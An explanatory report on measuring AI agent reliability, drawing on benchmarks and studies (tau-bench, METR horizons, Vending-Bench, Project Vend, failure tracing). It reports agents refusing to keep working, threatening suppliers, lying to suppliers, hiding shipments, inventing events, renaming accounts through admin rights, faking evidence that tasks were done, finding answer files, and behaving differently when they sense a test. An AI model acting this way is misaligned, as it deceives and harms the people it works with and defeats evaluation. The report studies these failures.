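A company could use the agent with fixed abilities for the tasks it can do and send the rest to staff. The other agent would be more useful where software can check whether a result is correct, because it will nearly always produce a correct one within eight attempts.

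To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes, c, and calculate

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in six of ten runs, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 33%. Squaring the success rate would give 36%, which is too high because it also counts each successful run paired with itself.

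### The original scores and the faulty tasks

In 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%. If it had had a 61.2% chance of solving every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. It would have been 61.2% if the agent had always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest. The actual figure lies between the two, so some tasks were much harder for the agent than others, but its results on the same task also varied by chance.

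Yao and colleagues traced 36 failed shop runs to the agent. In 55% of them, it called a tool with a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. It made a wrong decision in 25% and completed only part of the request in 19%. One wrong decision couldn't be undone because the shop allows only one exchange per order. The agent exchanged one item before dealing with the other, so the customer couldn't exchange the second. The simulated customer had approved the first exchange without knowing the rule. Yao and colleagues didn't test Reflexion, because an agent serving a real customer has only one chance.

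The airline scores are seriously flawed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in 2025, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A wrong answer key makes a competent agent fail every time, as if it couldn't do the task. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose clearly for all the agents they compared.

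*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds a telecoms company where the customer can also use tools. This resembles technical support, where the agent can't make every change itself.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, the set of questions for general assistants. Their twelve metrics cover four properties:

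- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- Robustness is whether accuracy survives tool faults, changes in data formats and rewording of the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

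The overall reliability score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if exactly half succeed. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. The first version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, and the group corrected it in the final paper. The new formula slightly overstates consistency when there are so few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2, because five runs can't split equally.

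Over 24 months, reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they didn't become clearly better at identifying which answers were wrong. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can attempt a task in more ways.

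Most agents handled tool faults well, but these faults were explicit errors, such as timeouts and malformed responses. Kraishan found that agents notice explicit errors much more often than plausible wrong values. Rewording the request caused more trouble than the tool faults did. On the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how reliability is scored. On Princeton's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency because it fails so consistently, whereas an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. An agent that improves from constant failure to occasional success becomes less consistent. A weak model's high starting score also leaves less room for improvement, so the two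 trends aren't directly comparable. The lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence of a gap, although the group used only one harness for each benchmark.

In earlier GAIA tests, some agents had found the answers in a file on the test machine or on public websites. The group removed the answers from the file and blocked the common sites before the final runs.

### Longer tasks and an uneven decline

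Customer-service requests are short. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) varied task length as well as repeating each task. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, with three attempts per task and two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. The table shows results for the ReAct harness. Scores in the last three rows include partial credit for completed parts of a task.

| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
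|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed, all types | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The times are estimates of how long a person would need. Success fell as tasks got longer, but not steadily, and the longest tasks were slightly easier than the next longest. Success on document processing hardly declined. Human time is a poor guide to the number of steps in which an agent can go wrong, because a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

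Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, but their calculation gives the opposite result for eight of the ten models. They count tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as the shortest ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so independent errors would predict 0.758^4, or 33%, on the longer ones. It completed only 22.2%. DeepSeek V3 completed 84.8% of the longer tasks, compared with a prediction of 74%.

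They attribute the supposed extra decline to errors that cluster, although at a given average error rate clustering makes error-free runs more likely.

They also suggest that splitting very long tasks into short ones could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. That would be true only if just one part had to succeed. If each of a task's four parts succeeds 92.9% of the time, all four succeed only 74% of the time. Splitting a task helps when a check catches a failed part and the agent can redo it.

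The other harness let the agent save notes and added them to every prompt. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, six models did worse with the notes, and the other four did about the same. Khanal and colleagues suggest that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context. The result applies to a simple notepad, not to the more selective memory systems that improved agents in other tests.

### Same model, same task, different result

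A researcher can separate chance from difficulty by comparing a model's successful and failed runs on the same task. Lee (2026) did this in *Capable but Unreliable* with Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as email, calendars and online shops. Twenty-two models had attempted each task three times. Lee sorted the 2,286 model-task pairs that had three complete runs.

| Result of three attempts | Observed | If every attempt had the same chance |
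|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| All failed | 65.0% | 44.5% |
| Mixed | 22.5% | 54.2% |

The last column uses the overall success rate, about 23.6%. Real results were much more uniform within each combination of model and task than that calculation predicts, so differences between models and tasks explain a large part of the failures. But three failures don't prove that a model can't do a task, because a model with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time.

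Lee then looked for what distinguished successful from failed runs in the mixed group. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's similarity to this list is the number of tools they share divided by the number that appear in either. On this scale from 0 to 1, successful runs averaged 0.06 higher than failed ones. The difference wasn't clear in the first half of a run and grew towards the end.

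A tool call outside the list also raised the probability of another such call by 22.7 percentage points. Lee concludes that runs gradually drift from the usual solution and that this drift causes failure.

The comparison rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but it doesn't establish that conclusion. A run that has already failed may never reach the last tools on the list, such as the one that sends the finished report. Failure would then cause the difference in tools, which would also explain why the difference appears late. Two unlisted calls in a row may also just be part of the same piece of work.

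Lee estimates that restarting the least typical third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this improvement without running the experiment, assuming that restarted runs would stick to the usual tools as closely as successful runs do and that this would improve their results. In a live system, a restart also wouldn't undo emails already sent or records already changed.

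### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do many of them and takes an average of their successful times. For the others, it estimates how long a person would need. Agents attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives

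80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is about a tenth.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, in human working time, for an agent that hasn't failed yet. If this rate is constant, success falls exponentially and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life:

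p = 0.5^(t / h)

An agent with a 50% chance on one day's work would have a 25% chance on two days' work. This is the horizon-length formula from the running-sum experiment, with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The measured ratios are lower:

| Model and method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original 2025 estimate | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
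| Claude Opus 4.6, standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same β for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for errors in task times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |

The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is within the margin of error of Ord's prediction. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the method, but all three versions are well below 0.32.

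Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which lets the hazard rate change:

p = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

With k equal to 1, this is Ord's model. A k below 1 means the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon, which is close to the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6. Hamilton's results persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

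### Chance or difficulty

A falling hazard might mean that agents become more dependable during a run, perhaps by fixing their mistakes, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce it. These curves can't separate the two explanations, because they use only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong, and they compare different tasks of different lengths.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and its hazard is constant within each task. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Some short tasks are hard for the agent, which lowers the 80% horizon, and some long tasks are easy, which makes the success rate on long tasks higher than expected. The fitted curves are therefore consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that some models made more errors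 as a run continued.

GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, about 97% of tasks would have had mixed results over six attempts.

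A 50% success rate at a given length therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance on every task of that length. Further attempts would help a company using the agent mainly on the third of tasks with mixed results, and only if something could recognise the successful attempts. Solving the tasks that always failed would take a better model, better tools or the missing information. The length of a new task doesn't show which group it belongs to.

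### The newest estimates and their limits

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest published 50% horizon in March 2026, at about 12 hours. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. In May, it added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 at that point.

The warning reflects a shortage of long tasks. METR has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it has timed people on only five of them. None takes more than 30 hours. The choice of tasks also affects the results at shorter lengths. When METR enlarged and revised its set in early 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, but the estimate for the period since 2019 remained about seven months.

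Results for the strongest models also depend on the shape of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, which flattened its curve. METR calculated that if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its headline figure, the 50% horizon, would have dropped from 12 hours to 9 despite the better performance. Its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts the model's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the difference mostly reflects a few optimisation problems that suit this model. The human times are also uncertain, as METR estimates that one person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length in only 80% of cases.

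Time horizon estimates are most uncertain at the high success rates that many jobs require. Hamilton's and METR's curves fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Even a precise time horizon would apply only to similar work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it timed were new to the project, so an employee who knew it well might be much faster. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and also when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an automatic test.

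The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent can run a business for 12 hours, let alone for the simulated year that Vending-Bench requires.

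## Vending-Bench: running a simulated business

In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for months. Each decision is simple, such as how many cans of cola to order, but a run uses more than 20 million tokens. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine models, and all of them had runs that broke down, often after the agent misread a delivery date. The best models of late 2026 keep the machine running for a simulated year. Agents that run real shops have improved too, but people still have to get them out of bad deals.

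### The business and its tools

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. It has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices, fill the machine and collect the cash. Its own tools let it search the web, read and send email, check its bank balance and storeroom, and wait for the next day. For physical work, it sends written instructions to a second agent, which can fill the machine, collect cash, change prices and count the machine's stock. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

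GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about their products. Goods arrive a few days after the agent orders them. GPT-4o also gives each product a reference price, a baseline sales level, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Software uses these values to calculate each day's sales, adjusting for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

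The model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. For anything older, it has a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database that it can search by meaning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is all its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

### Results in 2025

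Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours through a similar text interface.

| Player | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Mean day sales stopped | Mean day context filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
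| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) | not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

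Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth but made a gain in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. Each also had a run with no sales. In its best run, Sonnet tracked the sales of each product and found that sales were higher at weekends, but it kept ordering new stock when it could have refilled the machine from its storeroom.

The human comparison is rough. The person got through only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini lasted up to 222, so some models had much longer to make money. There was also only one human run, which isn't enough to show how much human results vary, though the person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played.

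### How a misread delivery date ended a run

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent believed its orders had arrived when they were still on the way. According to Backlund and Petersson, this mistake usually began with a supplier's email giving an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods were there, although they might arrive later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got an error because the goods weren't in the storeroom. It could have waited for the delivery notice or checked the storeroom again later.

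The agent had also misread the rules. The business would fail after ten days without paying the fee, not ten days without a sale.

| Message | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 190 | Searched for emergency contacts for a vending machine failure |
| 193 | Emailed an "Executive Team" about a critical failure |
| 245 | Announced that it was closing the business |
| 311 | Complained that the $2 daily fee was an unauthorised charge |
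| 359 | Reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime |
| 391 | Declared the business dead and refused to continue |
| 1,076 | Sent an empty message, the last of the run |

The agent had evidence that it was wrong. The fee continued because the business was still open, but the agent interpreted it as theft. By its own count, it still had $476, nearly all of its starting money. After it refused to continue, the harness kept prompting it to use its tools, but it still hadn't gone back to work 685 messages later.

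Those reminders contained nothing about the delivery. The simulated clock moved only when the agent used a tool, so when it refused to use any, it also stopped receiving new information. Its recent context filled with its own statements that the business was dead. As in the running-sum experiment, these may have made similar mistakes more likely.

Other models made the same initial mistake and then failed in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent daily threats of legal action and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

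Recovery was rare. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old delivery email and noticed that the date was later than its attempt to fill the machine. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

### Whether a full context caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns and when the context filled up. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full, whereas Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with larger contexts than smaller ones.

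These results rule out the simplest explanation, that agents work well until the context window is full and then fail. But they don't support the paper's broader suggestion that the breakdowns are unrelated to memory limits. Once the window is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so an agent could lose an important fact weeks later. The test with larger contexts also suggests that longer histories do some harm.

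The low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Its mean and lowest scores are identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Without it, the correlation in the published figures is 0.81. Even that wouldn't prove that a full context causes breakdowns, because a model that uses fewer tokens per simulated day would tend to fill its context later and also break down later.

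### What an average hides

Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs ended with an average of $572, but four of them failed within days without a sale. Those four can't have ended with more than the initial $500, so the fifth must have ended with between $859 and $955. The average doesn't show how often the agent failed, which someone choosing an agent would want to know.

The on-track and off-track model also fits these runs better than a steady error rate per step, with a recovery rate close to zero once an agent has given up. Many of the agents' mistakes did little harm, such as Sonnet's unnecessary orders, but one false belief could end a run. In Sonnet's failed run, 64% of the messages came after the agent had refused to continue. Averaging that run with the successful ones would give a moderate error rate throughout, which no actual run had.

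A small number of runs can easily miss such failures. If an agent breaks down in one run out of ten, five runs will all go well 59% of the time. The scoring also limits how much a failure can lower an agent's average, since an agent can lose little more than its $500 but has no upper limit on its profit. A real business could lose more, because it could also owe refunds or be bound by a bad contract.

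### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, replaced the test with a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The score is the final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original test.

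The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) with November standings from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs.

| Model | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
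| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

In 2025, all models used their tools much less after about 120 days. The top models no longer show this decline. Andon Labs reports that they now use tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. Results still vary between runs. In September, Andon Labs published margins of 5% to 19% of the average balance for the ten leading models. These margins don't show the worst run, and five or six runs per model may be too few to catch a rare breakdown. Weaker models can still do very badly. Grok 4.3, for example, ended the year with an average of $35.

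A high balance also doesn't show how the agent earned it. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Andon Labs read the agents' reasoning, notes and emails, and found that three recent models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged the lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 added a policy of hiding duplicate shipments to its notes, where it could affect later decisions.

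Claude Fable 5.2 had a different problem. It recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper, including how the software calculates demand. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap, and it treated customer complaints as test questions. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary. According to 新智元, Andon Labs blames the low score on weak bargaining and poor memory as well as this caution. Fable was right that the business wasn't real, so its score may partly reflect how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

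### Project Vend, phase one

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the best-documented case, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and also acted as the wholesaler, which the agent was not told.

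The shop lost money. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but it also turned down easy profits. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts.

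Claudius didn't reliably learn from these mistakes. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. An agent can accept a correction in conversation and still return to its old behaviour if nothing in its tools or procedures changes.

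On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee said that Sarah didn't exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius sent several emails to Anthropic's security team.

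Claudius then realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting in which security staff explained that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. That meeting never happened either. Claudius returned to normal afterwards, but an agent can't be relied on to recover by inventing an explanation. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or exactly why it ended.

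### Project Vend, phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

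According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Adding a separate agent for custom clothing and gifts also worked well, probably because the two agents had clearly different jobs.

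Anthropic also added a supervising agent, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, to set targets and control spending, but it was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. At night, Seymour and Claudius sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so Seymour shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

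The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and prompts during the same period, and its staff also grew tired of asking for discounts.

Claudius remained easy to mislead. Both agents were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered later, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that another employee was the new CEO. In each case, a person supplied the missing information or took back control.

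Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the phase-one and phase-two setups. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. The same article describes a larger AI-run shop in San Francisco that had no customers during a visit and was losing money quickly.

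In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed 15 real online businesses that AI agents had devised and were running. Together the businesses had made 12 sales, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence of whether the agents will eventually succeed. But the agents also have to find customers, which Vending-Bench doesn't test because its software supplies them whenever the machine has stock at a reasonable price.

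## Ninety-five failed runs: where errors enter and why they persist

In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the address of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". After guessing two web addresses and running two searches without success, it sent Mike Chen, a different colleague, the question it had addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

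The agent had evidence of both mistakes, since the directory listed two people called Alex Turner and the message window showed Mike Chen's name. Wang and colleagues use this run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* to introduce a study of 95 other failures, which they traced from the first fault to the end of the run. In most, the fault entered early, the run contained evidence against it, and nothing removed it. But the study covers only failed runs, so it can't measure how often agents recover, and larger studies from 2026 are needed to put its results in context.

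### Tracing a failure to its start

The 95 runs come from multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different prompts pass messages to one another. Most (88) are from Who&When, a set of 184 failed attempts at general research questions. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts mark the decisive mistake in each attempt, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the attempt succeed. The experts spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

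The other seven runs come from the data behind MAST, a list of 14 types of failure introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). MAST describes symptoms, such as repeating a step or accepting work without checking it properly.

In each run, Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The annotator recorded how the fault spread, whether anything contradicted it, whether anyone noticed, what the agents did about it, and which kinds of check could have caught it. The annotator had to link each of these events to a specific place in the log.

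The study's main weakness is that Claude labelled the runs, with a separate instance reading each one, and no person labelled a sample for comparison. Wang and colleagues did compare Claude's starting points with the experts' decisive mistakes, which Claude hadn't used. The two coincided in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, while Claude's came earlier in 37 and later in 11. They were within one step of each other in 66% of the shorter runs and 45% of the longer ones. A random guess would come that close about 31% of the time in a nine-step run and 9% in a 33-step run, the typical lengths in the two groups, so the labels aren't arbitrary.

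### Early faults

In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median distance from the fault to the failed output was 67% of the run's length.

| What went wrong first | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or input | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
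| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

Some of the fabrications were placeholders. In one case, an agent passed the file path "path_to_local_copy" to a tool, which then reported success. About 23 of the 25 came from one system, CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of supposed experts. Its agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the 26% may not hold for newer agents.

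The faults also appear early partly because Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest one. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) got a similar result when they looked for the error that decided the outcome, whether or not it came first. They studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. A model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run.

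The 1,184 failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had reached the point after which the agent never recovered, though recovery may still have been possible. The first visible sign of trouble typically came later, around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder before an error message appeared at step 23.

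*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in 3,211 failed runs of multi-round discussions. Problems with correcting errors and reaching a decision outnumbered isolated first-round mistakes, and many appeared after the agents first saw one another's answers. An agent working alone never sees other agents' answers, so the difference may come from the type of system.

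Two studies of fabrication appear to conflict because they define it differently. Wang and colleagues counted any invented fact and found that 26% of failures began with one. Zhao and colleagues counted only false evidence that the task was complete. They found it in 26% of failed runs, but 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return, so they conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not its cause.

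### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on; together these make up 88% of the 68 runs. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

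An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, including some runs where no problem had been clearly flagged. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it.

Neither result is a rate for agents in general. The data include only failed runs, so they leave out any agent that used the evidence and succeeded. When an agent repaired one mistake but failed because of another, the annotator would have traced the failure to the second mistake. In most of the 11 runs where Claude's starting point came later than the experts', for example, the agent had already repaired the mistake the experts chose.

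In 71% of the 610 successful runs that Zhao and colleagues included, the agent recovered from at least one error. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37% of the failed ones. This supports the idea that agents often fail to use evidence they already have. However, a successful run has no point of no return, so its agent had more time to respond.

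A fairer test would start every agent from a known error. According to Wang and colleagues, the CUA-Recovery benchmark does this with 2,250 faulty desktop states, and the best result for recognising that something was wrong was only 44%.

### Why a new plan keeps the old mistake

In Magentic-One, which produced 29 of the 95 runs, an orchestrator directs other agents, such as a web surfer and a coder, and records their progress. The orchestrator often detected that the agents were stuck in a loop and wrote a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but relied on the same assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

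This happens because a loop detector shows that the actions aren't working but not why. The model then writes its new plan from a context that still states the false belief as fact. Suppose the user wants dinner on Friday 11 December, but the agent has noted the date as the 10th, and its chosen restaurant is full that night. After several failed searches it tries another restaurant, then another booking site, then an earlier time. Each change is sensible, but every search uses the wrong date. To recover, the agent has to check its notes against the user's request and correct them.

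Coding agents do something similar. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent mainly tried to fix the wrong problem after the point of no return. These attempts lasted a median of 21 steps, compared with five for successful recoveries, and accounted for 39% of the steps agents wasted after that point. A long repair may therefore be a reason to question the diagnosis, although harder problems also take longer to fix.

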